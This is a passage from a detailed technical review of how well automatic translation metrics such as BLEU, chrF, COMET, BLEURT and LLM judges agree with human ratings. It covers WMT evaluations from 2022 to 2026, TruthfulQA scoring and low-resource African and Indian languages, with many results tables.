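One set of ratings from 2022 produced the opposite result. For six language pairs into English, WMT had crowd workers compare each translation with the reference instead of the source. chrF agreed with their ratings about which system was better for 66.6% of system pairs, BLEU for 65.3% and BLEURT-20 for 65.0%. MetricX XXL, which had done best against the expert ratings, fell to 62.0%.

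Freitag and colleagues conclude that these ratings are unfit for testing metrics. The organisers had already thrown out 63% of the annotations for failing quality checks. Freitag and colleagues think the remaining workers had an incentive to compare the wording quickly without understanding it, which is roughly what an overlap metric does. This explanation fits the results well, but it is somewhat risky to judge raters partly by whether they agree with the favoured metrics. The earlier finding that crowd workers often failed to rank professional human translations above machine output is better evidence.

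More careful ratings can also give conflicting results. For English–German in 2022, correlations with bilingual raters' 0-to-100 scores were 0.811 for chrF, 0.707 for BLEURT-20 and 0.493 for BLEU. With MQM ratings, chrF's correlation was only 0.346, and its rank among the metrics changed. The two tests didn't use exactly the same systems, so the rating protocol may not be the only cause of the difference.

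A bad reference can also distort the results. The Chinese–English reference in 2023 had an MQM penalty of 4.83 points per segment, higher than those of 11 of the 15 machine systems in the test. Freitag and colleagues built a substitute from the translation of each segment that the raters had penalized least, which had a penalty of 0.66. Every reference-based metric agreed better with the raters when it used this substitute, at both the system and segment levels.

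Users couldn't build this substitute reference themselves without first getting expert ratings of all the translations. It may also favour the systems that supplied most of its segments. For English–German, where the human reference was better than every machine system, the same procedure barely changed the segment-level correlations. A poor reference can lower the correlations, so it makes sense to check its quality before concluding that the metric is at fault.

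### "Stop using BLEU"

The subtitle of WMT's 2022 report began "Stop Using BLEU". Kocmi and colleagues had reached the same conclusion a year earlier and recommended COMET as the main metric, with chrF as a secondary metric and as a fallback for languages that COMET doesn't support.

This was sound advice for choosing one main metric for a well-resourced language. BLEURT and COMET matched the judgements of Microsoft's raters and WMT's experts better than BLEU did, on several kinds of text. chrF is as easy to run as BLEU and usually agreed with people at least as well. But the gap between chrF and BLEU was often only a point or two, so the case for chrF over BLEU is weaker than the case for a learned metric over either.

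The evidence covers a limited range of languages. WMT's expert-rated tests used three language pairs a year. From 2022 to 2024, they covered six different pairs and five target languages: English, German, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. The broader tests add languages such as Czech, Japanese and Ukrainian, but their ratings are less detailed. Microsoft's archive is far larger, but Kocmi and colleagues say it isn't enough to determine how reliable the metrics are for low-resource languages or for pairs without English.

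A learned metric is not safe to use alone just because it agrees better with human ratings on average, since these tests rarely included the fluent but unrelated text that BLEURT can overrate. When BLEURT and chrF disagree widely, the translations are still worth checking, even if BLEURT is more often right.

### Data-to-text, summaries and truthful answers

There is less evidence outside translation. WebNLG is one of the tasks closest to translation, because the database entries determine the text's content, but BLEURT's good results there were for English. The 2020 round also included Russian, and evaluating Russian texts requires a multilingual metric and separate human ratings.

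Summaries are harder than translations to score against a reference, because two good summaries of an article can select different facts. Low overlap may then reflect a different choice of content, while a summary with one invented detail can still match most of the reference. A learned metric that uses only the reference can't check that detail against the article. Raters also agree less about summaries than about translations, which limits how closely even a good metric can match their ratings. Researchers now often give an LLM judge the article and ask it to assess accuracy, coverage and style separately.

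TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced in 2021, uses these metrics for a different purpose. It has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and several false reference answers. BLEURT or BLEU compares a model's answer with all of them, and the score is:

score = highest similarity to a true answer − highest similarity to a false answer

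A positive score counts as truthful, but true and false answers often use nearly the same words. For example, the true reference might be "cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" and the false one "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis". If a model answers "it is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", the answer is correct but contains the whole false reference.

| Metric | Similarity to true reference | Similarity to false reference | Result |
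|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, with smoothing | 16.8 | 39.3 | −22.5, counted as false |
| chrF | 67.6 | 92.6 | −25.0, counted as false |

A longer list of references makes this less likely but can't rule it out. BLEURT is more likely to detect that "it is a myth" reverses the claim, though its training on translations didn't make it particularly good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

The benchmark also came with a version of GPT-3 trained on human verdicts to label answers as true or false. It agreed with people on 90% to 96% of answers, depending on the model that wrote them. Many later evaluations use an LLM judge in the same role, or use the benchmark's multiple-choice version, which needs no similarity metric.

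## Agreement on harder texts and more varied languages

At WMT 2025, chrF and BLEU agreed with human raters better than COMET-22 did, reversing the ranking of the previous years. The test covered 16 language pairs instead of three, with longer and deliberately difficult texts. Lavie and colleagues called the result surprising, and each explanation they tested accounts for only part of it. In 2026 chrF again finished slightly ahead of COMET-22, while the best LLM judges beat both.

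### The 2025 test

Thirteen of the 16 language pairs were from English into Czech, Estonian, Icelandic, Russian, Ukrainian, Serbian, Italian, Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The other three were Czech–German, Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese. The texts were news, short stories, social media posts and video transcripts. A program picked the passages by estimating their difficulty from the source text alone. Most segments were about a paragraph long, whereas WMT had used single sentences up to 2024. Each pair had output from about 20 systems.

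The organisers used chrF to measure how much the systems' translations of each passage differed, and people rated only the half of the passages with the largest differences. This may have helped chrF a little, because it removed passages on which the systems' chrF scores would have been similar.

English–Italian and English–Maasai had no references, so chrF and BLEU couldn't score them. For the other 14 pairs, professional translators wrote references from scratch. In these results for the 14 pairs, the system figure is soft pairwise accuracy, the segment figure is accuracy with tie calibration, and the overall figure is the mean of the two:

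| Metric | Uses a reference | Overall | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER-Ref | Yes | 0.698 | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.674 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.672 | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.669 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| spBLEU | Yes | 0.668 | 0.784 | 0.551 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.662 | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.657 | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | Yes | 0.633 | 0.727 | 0.539 |
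| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.593 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Candidate only | No | 0.533 | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Source only | No | 0.351 | 0.509 | 0.193 |

TASER-Ref has OpenAI's reasoning model o3 assess the translation. YiSi-1 resembles BERTScore but gives rare words more weight. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 got a short prompt with the source and the translation, and had to answer with a whole number from 0 to 100.

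The program that reads only the source scored about 0.5 for systems and 0.2 for segments, which indicates the effective floor of each scale. chrF beat COMET-22 by a substantial margin for systems (0.080) and a small one for segments (0.015). GPT-4.1 ranked systems better than any other metric in the test, but on single segments it did slightly worse than the program that reads only the candidate translation.

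### Results by language

Each cell gives the system figure first and the segment figure second.

| Language pair | chrF | BLEU | COMET-22 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–German | 0.896 / 0.556 | 0.873 / 0.540 | 0.773 / 0.536 | 0.899 / 0.464 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 0.707 / 0.490 | 0.661 / 0.475 | 0.764 / 0.517 | 0.847 / 0.404 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 0.847 / 0.625 | 0.853 / 0.628 | 0.674 / 0.472 | 0.868 / 0.531 |
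| English–Bhojpuri | 0.847 / 0.665 | 0.872 / 0.644 | 0.712 / 0.611 | 0.777 / 0.563 |
| English–Czech | 0.772 / 0.550 | 0.734 / 0.539 | 0.676 / 0.552 | 0.869 / 0.469 |
| English–Estonian | 0.846 / 0.591 | 0.794 / 0.567 | 0.732 / 0.590 | 0.840 / 0.522 |
| English–Icelandic | 0.893 / 0.730 | 0.879 / 0.693 | 0.883 / 0.699 | 0.929 / 0.660 |
| English–Japanese | 0.813 / 0.525 | 0.803 / 0.512 | 0.462 / 0.493 | 0.761 / 0.454 |
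| English–Korean | 0.852 / 0.465 | 0.827 / 0.466 | 0.806 / 0.474 | 0.877 / 0.503 |
| English–Russian | 0.542 / 0.492 | 0.540 / 0.489 | 0.557 / 0.514 | 0.816 / 0.458 |
| English–Serbian | 0.840 / 0.589 | 0.844 / 0.582 | 0.784 / 0.582 | 0.888 / 0.506 |
| English–Ukrainian | 0.677 / 0.520 | 0.638 / 0.515 | 0.689 / 0.540 | 0.781 / 0.434 |
| English–Chinese | 0.658 / 0.479 | 0.632 / 0.475 | 0.652 / 0.496 | 0.798 / 0.415 |
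| Japanese–Chinese | 0.857 / 0.487 | 0.837 / 0.482 | 0.766 / 0.465 | 0.940 / 0.464 |

chrF ranked systems better than COMET-22 in 11 of the 14 pairs, and single segments better in eight. Egyptian Arabic and Japanese account for nearly half of its lead on systems. Without them, the averages would be 0.782 and 0.733. On single segments, leaving out Arabic alone cuts chrF's lead from 0.015 to 0.005.

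With an Egyptian reference, chrF and BLEU can easily penalize the many systems that wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, because the two varieties often use different words. A learned metric may treat them as equivalent because the meaning is the same. COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET that uses only the source and the candidate, reached 0.140 for Arabic systems, so far below 0.5 that it must have consistently ranked the systems raters disliked above those they liked. MetricX-25 reached only 0.322 with a reference, even though its input can name the dialect.

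The Japanese result is less certain. WMT collected a second set of ratings for the pairs that used ESA. Against these ratings, COMET-22's system figure for Japanese rises from 0.462 to 0.576, while chrF's falls from 0.813 to 0.734. But across the 12 ESA pairs with references, the averages barely change, from 0.778 to 0.777 for chrF and from 0.697 to 0.703 for COMET-22, so one group of unusual raters can't have caused the reversal.

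The choice of statistic for ranking systems made little difference. When Lavie and colleagues used ordinary pairwise accuracy instead of soft pairwise accuracy, chrF went from 0.789 to 0.783, BLEU from 0.770 to 0.767 and COMET-22 from 0.709 to 0.701. Soft pairwise accuracy relied on averages of BLEU's segment scores, but ordinary pairwise accuracy can use the standard BLEU score for the whole test set, which sums counts across segments. If summing the counts harmed BLEU as much as Cavalin and colleagues found, BLEU should have dropped much further.

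### Systems tuned on learned metrics

Some of the translation systems had been trained using automatic metrics. A system tuned on COMET can get a high COMET score without translating equally well, as happened with systems tuned on BLEURT. Lavie and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with systems that were unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

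| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Candidate only | 0.572 | 0.684 |

chrF's lead over COMET-22 shrinks from 0.080 to 0.016, so tuning could explain about four fifths of the gap on systems. It is the best-supported of the explanations. Still, COMET-22 only catches up with chrF and doesn't regain the clear lead it had in 2024. Removing systems also changes how far apart the remaining ones are, which may account for some of the improvement.

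The candidate-only program improved more than any other metric in the table, although developers have little reason to tune a system on it. Tuning on one learned metric probably produces text with features that other learned metrics also score highly, such as a certain kind of fluency.

WMT may have made this worse by using automatic scores to choose which systems people would rate. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that such scores may favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own translations. Systems that learned metrics had overrated were therefore more likely to reach the raters, and underrated systems could be dropped without anyone noticing the mistake. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate all the systems.

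### Poor references

Reference quality may explain why chrF did badly in some languages, but it can't explain why chrF beat COMET-22. In the human ratings, the reference ranked first alone for English–Arabic, English–Estonian, English–Icelandic, English–Japanese and Japanese–Chinese. It ranked near the middle for English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German.

The average chrF score for ranking systems fell from 0.851 on the language pairs with the best references to 0.699 on those with the poorest. BLEU's fell by about as much (0.151). The average for COMET-22, which also uses the source text, fell much less, from 0.703 to 0.661, but chrF's was still slightly higher on the pairs with the poorest references.

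Poor references may not explain chrF's drop. In Czech–German, which had a poor reference, chrF reached 0.896, its best result in any pair. The whole drop comes from Russian and Chinese. Machine translation into those languages is already very good, so the reference ranks lower and the systems are closer together and harder to order. chrF was also weak in both Ukrainian pairs, neither of which was in the poor-reference group.

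LLM judges that used no reference also performed differently in the two groups. GPT-4.1 did 0.030 worse on the pairs with poor references, but Command R7B, a much smaller model, did 0.201 better on them. The smaller model may be better at Russian, Chinese and German than at Icelandic or Egyptian Arabic.

### Training on ratings of other texts

Learned metrics may also do worse on texts unlike those in their training data. Lavie and colleagues cite *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) as earlier evidence of this. COMET-22 was trained mostly on ratings of single sentences from 2017 to 2019, but the 2025 test used paragraphs from stories, posts and video transcripts, some in languages new to WMT.

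A comparison with BERTScore supports this explanation. BERTScore and COMET-22 both use the language model XLM-RoBERTa, but BERTScore, which is not trained on human ratings, scored higher (0.662 against 0.624). YiSi-1, which uses the same model for every target language except Chinese, scored higher still. XLM-RoBERTa was therefore good enough to produce scores close to chrF's. COMET-22's training on ratings, or the way it reduces each text to one vector, seems to have lowered its score on this test. Newer ratings did not solve the problem, since MetricX-25 was trained on ratings up to 2023 and still scored below chrF.

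Lavie and colleagues add that learned metrics tend to give lower and more variable scores in low-resource languages. The greater variability would reduce a metric's agreement with human judgement here, but lower scores alone wouldn't, because the test compares only translations into the same language.

Long segments also allow an error that is rare in single sentences, in which a translation starts faithfully and then drifts into fluent but irrelevant text. Tan and colleagues used a language model to write such translations for *CoDrift*, one of the 2025 challenge sets, and COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave them high scores. A reference would help to reveal the drift. References also helped in the main test, where MetricX-25 scored 0.633 overall with them and 0.602 without, and TASER scored 0.698 with them and 0.666 without.

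### Why LLM judges did badly on single segments

Claude 4 ranked systems very well (0.833) but segments poorly (0.352). Llama 4 Maverick's segment figure, 0.176, was even lower than the source-only program's. A likely reason is that the prompt asked for a whole number and described what 0, 33, 66 and 100 meant, which encourages a model to use a few round values.

A judge that gives 85 to six translations of the same paragraph hasn't ranked them, and each tie counts as a mistake if the human scores differ. The human scores usually did differ, as the source-only program's score of 0.193 implies that no more than about a fifth of them were tied. Ties matter much less when a system's scores are averaged over many segments, because small differences in how often the judge gives 85 or 90 are enough to separate the systems.

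GEMBA-V2 is some evidence for this. Its developer's paper is subtitled "Ten Judgments Are Better Than One", and combining several judgements produces finer scores. GEMBA-V2 reached 0.533 on segments, against 0.489 for GPT-4.1, even though it used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and had no reference. Its prompt was also different, so the number of judgements may not be the only reason for the higher score.

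Lavie and colleagues tried a second statistic at the system level but not at the segment level. Much of chrF's segment-level lead over the LLM judges may therefore come from how the test counts ties.

### Catastrophic translations

Spotting complete failures, such as text in the wrong language or script, is a different task from ranking typical translations. Lavie and colleagues counted a translation as catastrophic if the first rater gave it less than 10 out of 100. They then tested how well low scores from each metric, and from the second raters, identified these translations. They measured this with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic) and recall (the share of catastrophic translations that are flagged). For each metric they used the threshold that gave the highest F1, so a user who has to guess the threshold would do worse.

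| Rater or metric | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| COMETKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| BERTScore | 84% | 51% | 50% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| BLEU | 80% | 39% | 18% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Source only | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic column makes most metrics look far better than they are. If a share p of the translations is catastrophic, a program that flags everything has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so:

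F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

An F1 of 76% corresponds to a p of about 61%. Many metrics in the full results score exactly 76%, so they probably did no better than flagging everything. The segment results fit this estimate. About 37% of the pairs of Arabic translations had tied human scores, as expected if 61% of the translations received the same score, presumably 0 (0.61 × 0.61 = 0.37). chrF's 80% is therefore only a little better than flagging everything.

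### The puzzle of the Serbian script

Some systems wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. This failure should be very easy to detect with chrF, because even a perfect translation in the wrong script scores close to zero. Yet chrF's F1 for Serbian was 17%, and Lavie and colleagues don't explain why.

By the same formula, catastrophic translations made up at most about 4% of the Serbian output. Suppose 40 of 1,000 translations were catastrophic, all in Latin script and all at the bottom of chrF's scale. For an F1 of 17%, chrF would have had to flag about 430 translations: the 40 catastrophic ones and about 390 others.

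The many false alarms probably don't come from raters giving decent ratings to most of the Latin-script output, though a rater who reads both alphabets might overlook the instruction. If raters had done so, chrF would have scored many good translations near zero and could hardly have ranked the Serbian systems as well as it did (0.840).

It seems more likely that most of the catastrophic translations weren't entirely in Latin script. They may have mixed the scripts, or been in Cyrillic with badly wrong content. chrF scores for ordinary paragraphs vary a lot because a free but correct translation of a hard text can share little with the reference, so a single threshold can't separate such translations from bad ones. COMETKiwi's 55% also supports this explanation, since that metric is given no instruction about the script and its scores must have reflected something else. The translations and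 ratings are public, so counting the Cyrillic letters in the catastrophic translations would settle the question.

Such a count needs no reference translation, so users can run it on their own output before scoring. It can't detect when a system produces Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, because both use the same script.

### The 2026 results

WMT's next test covered 21 language pairs. The task overview, WMT26 (2026), lists eight for participants to prioritise if they couldn't score them all: Czech–German, Czech–Vietnamese, Chinese–Japanese, and English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Indonesian and Northern Sámi.

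Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues presented the findings in October 2026. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on a family of translation models, reproduces these results for the eight priority pairs:

| Metric | Uses a reference | Overall | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.830 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.828 | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.746 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
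| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.736 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| spBLEU | Yes | 0.725 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| gemba-poly, with Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.697 | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| xCOMET XXL | Yes | 0.681 | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.677 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.575 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The system figure is again a form of soft pairwise accuracy. For segments, WMT replaced accuracy with Pairwise Difference Pearson, which doesn't count every tie as a full mistake. Because of this change, the segment and overall figures can't be compared with those from 2025.

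The LLM judges' advantage is now much bigger on segments than on systems. Gemini 3.6 Flash beat chrF by 0.135 on segments but by only 0.034 on systems. Newer models and the new statistic probably both contributed to the change since 2025, but the published figures don't separate their effects. chrF was not far behind the best judge at identifying the better of two systems.

*Hy-MT3* concludes that all the LLM-based evaluators clearly outperformed metrics such as chrF. Its table contradicts this, because gemba-poly runs on a language model and finished below chrF, COMET-22 and spBLEU. The choice of model and prompt still matters a great deal. But large commercial models may not be necessary. The conference schedule on Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

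Tencent's team also tested its own judge, TransRubric, which looks for errors and rates their severity before giving a score. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the underlying model, it reached 0.832, only 0.002 more than the same model with WMT's set-up.

In a second experiment, ten annotators and TransRubric scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. The annotators' scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. The comparison is uneven because the first figure measures disagreement among ten people, while the second measures how much TransRubric's scores vary between runs. Low variation also doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since TransRubric could make the same mistake in every run.

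In 59.9% of cases, the LLM judge TransRubric preferred the same translation as a standard based on expert revisions of the annotators' scores. The ten annotators averaged 54.7%, and TransRubric did better than seven of them. On this material, a good LLM judge was about as reliable as a single human rater.

### Machine output as the reference

WMT's switch in 2026 to references based on machine output could in theory help or harm overlap metrics.

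It could help because modern systems often produce similar wording. If the reference starts from that wording, fewer correct phrases count as mismatches, so a remaining difference is more likely to be an error. The substitute Chinese–English reference from 2023, built from the best-rated translations, had a similar benefit.

Making a reference by correcting a machine translation could distort scores, because the system that produced the draft, or a closely related one, gets credit for matching wording kept from the draft. If the person correcting the draft misses an error, candidate translations with the same error also score higher than those without it. An automatically selected reference may also reflect the biases of the metric that selected it.

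The results show no clear benefit to chrF from the new references. Its average for ranking systems rose from 0.789 in 2025 to 0.890 in 2026, but most of that rise comes from the change in the mix of languages. Four of the eight priority pairs were also in the 2025 test (Czech–German, and English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian and Icelandic), and chrF averaged 0.871 on those four that year, with references written from scratch. COMET-22 improved more, from an average of 0.766 on the same four pairs in 2025 to 0.862 in 2026. If the new references had mainly helped overlap metrics, chrF's lead over COMET-22 should have grown.

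This comparison is rough, because the systems, the rating protocol and half of the languages also changed. A better test would score the same translations against both a corrected draft and a reference written from scratch. Even without machine-made references, chrF had beaten COMET-22 in 2025.

### What the results imply for BLEURT

Neither year's baselines included BLEURT, so the results don't show whether its earlier lead over chrF held on the harder tests. The WMT organisers did use BLEURT in 2025, in a separate task where programs corrected machine translations. The program that raised BLEURT most, by 0.010 on average, lowered chrF. The task judged corrections by automatic scores, so this disagreement doesn't show which metric was closer to human judgement.

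Results for the metrics most like BLEURT give some reason to expect its agreement with human judgement to fall on harder texts. COMET-22 had almost the same overall result as BLEURT-20 in 2024 but dropped below chrF a year later. MetricX-25, which, like BLEURT, reads the candidate and reference together, was also below chrF that year. Like them, BLEURT-20 relies on ratings of older and mostly shorter texts, and its 512-token limit would cut off some of the longer paragraphs.

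BLEURT might have done better than COMET-22. Developers now tune systems on COMET more often than on BLEURT, and BLEURT has a different base model, so tuning may have inflated its scores less. It also ranked Japanese–Chinese systems better than COMET-22 did in 2024. And because BLEURT compares the candidate directly with the reference, it might have been more sensitive to the difference between Egyptian and Modern Standard Arabic, although MetricX-25 was not.

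BLEURT-20 would probably have finished closer to COMET-22 than to chrF in 2025, but this is a guess based on related metrics. Anyone with a graphics processor could check it, since WMT has released the translations, references and ratings.

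## Agreement in languages with little training data

chrF and BLEU need only a candidate and a reference, whatever the language. BLEURT, COMET and other learned metrics also depend on what their networks saw in training, which for most of the world's languages was very little. In tests on African and Indian languages, learned metrics beat chrF in some languages and fell far behind it in others.

### What a learned metric needs to have seen

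A learned metric's base model learns a language from ordinary text. Training on human ratings then determines which differences between candidate and reference lower the score. BLEURT-20's training data included both text and ratings for German but only text for Tamil. COMET-22's training data included neither for Fongbe, a West African language with about 2.3 million speakers.

Ratings carry over between languages more easily than vocabulary does. A network can use what it learns about omissions from German ratings to score Tamil, but it can't learn the meaning of a Fongbe word from them. The tokenizer still splits the word into pieces, the base model computes vectors for them, and the final layer produces an ordinary-looking score, so the output doesn't show that the word's meaning is missing. BLEURT-20 has the same weakness in languages that its base model wasn't trained on.

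### Text but no ratings

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *IndicMT Eval*, tested 16 metrics on translations from English into five Indian languages. For each language, experts with translation experience marked errors in 1,400 segments, mostly seven systems' versions of the same 200 sentences. These are the Kendall correlations for single segments:

| Metric | Gujarati | Hindi | Marathi | Malayalam | Tamil | Average |
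|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.132 | 0.298 | 0.189 | 0.205 |
| chrF++ | 0.287 | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.338 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.371 | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.390 | 0.374 | 0.344 |
| COMET, trained on DA | 0.403 | 0.390 | 0.306 | 0.419 | 0.412 | 0.386 |
| PRISM | 0.024 | 0.124 | 0.084 | 0.064 | −0.040 | 0.051 |

BLEURT-20 beat chrF++ in all five languages. Gujarati is the only one with ratings in BLEURT-20's training data, yet the metric's lead there (0.084) was slightly smaller than its average lead (0.094). One language is too little evidence to be sure, but training on text in a language seems to have mattered more than training on ratings in it. PRISM, a neural metric whose 39 training languages included only one Indian language, Bengali, did far worse than BLEU.

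BLEURT-20 also ranked whole systems better on average, with a Kendall correlation of 0.73 against 0.52 for chrF++. This is much weaker evidence because there were at most seven systems per language. In Malayalam, chrF++ had the higher correlation.

Esperanto is another language with plenty of text but no ratings in the training of COMET or MetricX. De Gibert and de Gibert (2026), in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, had one person per direction rank three systems' translations of 100 sentences. These are the shares of translation pairs that each metric put in the right order:

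| Direction | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–Esperanto | 52.2% | 55.8% | 59.5% | 66.3% |
| Esperanto–Spanish | 66.8% | 67.2% | 71.1% | 70.8% |

With about 300 pairs per direction, each figure has a standard error of roughly three points, so only MetricX's lead in the first row is clearly more than chance. Esperanto is also an easy case, because its Wikipedia has more than 380,000 articles and about 80% of its vocabulary comes from Romance languages, which the base models handle well.

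Metrics seem to agree less with human judgement in Indian languages with less text. *How Good is Zero-Shot MT Evaluation for Low Resource Indian Languages?* (2024) tested metrics on Assamese, Kannada, Maithili and Punjabi. The average correlations for a COMET model trained on MQM ratings were 0.254 and 0.354 on two correlation statistics. A COMET model of the same name had reached 0.402 and 0.557 in the five larger languages.

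### Embedding collapse

If a base model hardly knows a language, it may give nearly the same vector to sentences with quite different meanings. Researchers call this *embedding collapse*. They usually detect it by cosine similarity, which for two vectors u and v is:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) treat 0.5 to 0.7 as healthy for different sentences in one language, and anything above 0.95 as collapse. With XLM-RoBERTa, the base model of COMET-22, they measured 0.995 for Hausa and 0.996 for Fongbe. They conclude that the model can't tell sentences apart in either language.

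That conclusion goes too far. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first number, but a trained layer can separate them perfectly using only the second. The study also has no figure for English or French, so the high values may be a property of XLM-RoBERTa and not of the two languages. Hausa was in the model's training text and Fongbe wasn't, yet their values are almost identical. Larger studies have also found that COMET-22 tracks human ratings in Hausa to some extent.

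### The Hausa and Fongbe rankings

COMET's Fongbe scores are a better reason to distrust the metric. Adjovi and colleagues had four language models translate 2,500 English sentences into Fongbe. Three people then rated 50 translations from each of the best three models on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.18 | 18.63 | 0.356 | 2.20 |
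| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.97 | 15.60 | 0.365 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.87 | 9.00 | 0.375 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 5.30 | 0.432 | – |

COMET's ranking is the exact reverse of BLEU's. Nobody rated Qwen's output, so only the overlap metrics place it last, but COMET also put the system that people clearly preferred at the bottom. Collapse alone would make COMET's scores uninformative but wouldn't reverse the ranking. Weaker systems may have left more English in their output, which COMET can process and match to the source, but this is a guess that would need to be checked against the translations.

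The study's correlations with human ratings are weak evidence because they cover only three systems, and an unrelated metric has a one-in-six chance of ordering three systems correctly. The paper reports a correlation of 1.0 for both BLEU and chrF++ in Fongbe, but its printed rankings give 0.5, since both metrics put Claude above GPT-4o mini and the raters did the opposite. For Hausa it reports 0.5 for both metrics, but its printed chrF++ ranking gives −0.5. The mismatch might arise because the correlations were meant to come from the 50 rated sentences, while the printed metric rankings come from 2,500. In Hausa, BLEU, chrF++ and COMET all scored Claude higher than GPT-4o mini, while the raters preferred GPT-4o mini.

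Adjovi and colleagues recommend testing on at least 2,500 sentences, because Claude's BLEU for Hausa was 2.84 on 1,000 sentences and 14.91 on 10,000. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a 12-point gap. Their margin of error for the difference between GPT-4o mini and Gemini in Hausa was about 0.2 BLEU points on 10,000 sentences, which implies roughly 0.6 on 1,000. A failed run is a more likely explanation.

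### Adding text: AfriCOMET

Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023), in *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, collected ratings for 13 language pairs, most of them from English into African languages. At least two native speakers scored each translation from 0 to 100 for meaning, and the researchers dropped translations on which the raters differed by more than 34 points. They built AfriCOMET on AfroXLM-R, a version of XLM-RoBERTa trained further on text in 17 African languages, but the ratings they used to train AfriCOMET covered no African languages.

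These are the Spearman rank correlations for eight of the languages:

| Language | In XLM-RoBERTa | In AfroXLM-R | chrF++ | COMET-22 | AfriCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | Yes | Yes | 0.301 | 0.430 | 0.620 |
| Somali | Yes | Yes | 0.279 | 0.474 | 0.546 |
| Xhosa | Yes | Yes | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.146 |
| Igbo | No | Yes | 0.424 | 0.373 | 0.616 |
| Yoruba | No | Yes | 0.204 | 0.150 | 0.365 |
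| Kikuyu | No | No | 0.295 | 0.202 | 0.410 |
| Luo | No | No | 0.279 | 0.062 | 0.359 |
| Twi | No | No | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.101 |

chrF++ beat COMET-22 in all five languages that XLM-RoBERTa hadn't read, by 0.10 on average. COMET-22 won clearly in Hausa and Somali. Xhosa breaks the pattern, but more than half of the Xhosa translations had a perfect or near-perfect score, so there was little for any metric to rank.

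Across all 17 test sets, which include French, Arabic and several kinds of Yoruba text, AfriCOMET averaged 0.441, COMET-22 0.328, chrF++ 0.277 and BLEU 0.237. Much of the gain came from changing the base model from XLM-RoBERTa to AfroXLM-R, which raised the average from 0.344 to 0.406 with the same ratings and design. The rest came from training one network to score translations using the source, the reference or both.

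The better base model helped even in Kikuyu and Luo, which weren't in its training data. Kikuyu is related to Xhosa, which may explain its gain, but Luo isn't. Twi showed hardly any gain, and BLEU (0.204) remained the best of these metrics there.

Local ratings evidently don't help if they are few and noisy. When Wang and colleagues also trained on an existing set of African ratings, the rank correlations fell. That set covered 46 language pairs but only 99 source sentences, with one rater per translation.

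All the translations into a given language came from a single system, so these correlations show how well a metric separates well-translated sentences from badly translated ones, but not how well it ranks different systems.

### Adding ratings: SSA-COMET and Indic-COMET

In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set of more than 63,000 ratings for 13 African languages. Up to six systems translated news sentences into most of the languages, and two native speakers per language rated the output. The researchers trained the SSA-COMET metric on part of the ratings and tested it in ten languages, with about 900 to 1,200 translations in each.

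| Metric | Hausa | Twi | Wolof | Emakhuwa | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.312 | 0.364 | 0.476 | 0.181 | 0.374 |
| chrF++ | 0.402 | 0.502 | 0.572 | 0.414 | 0.486 |
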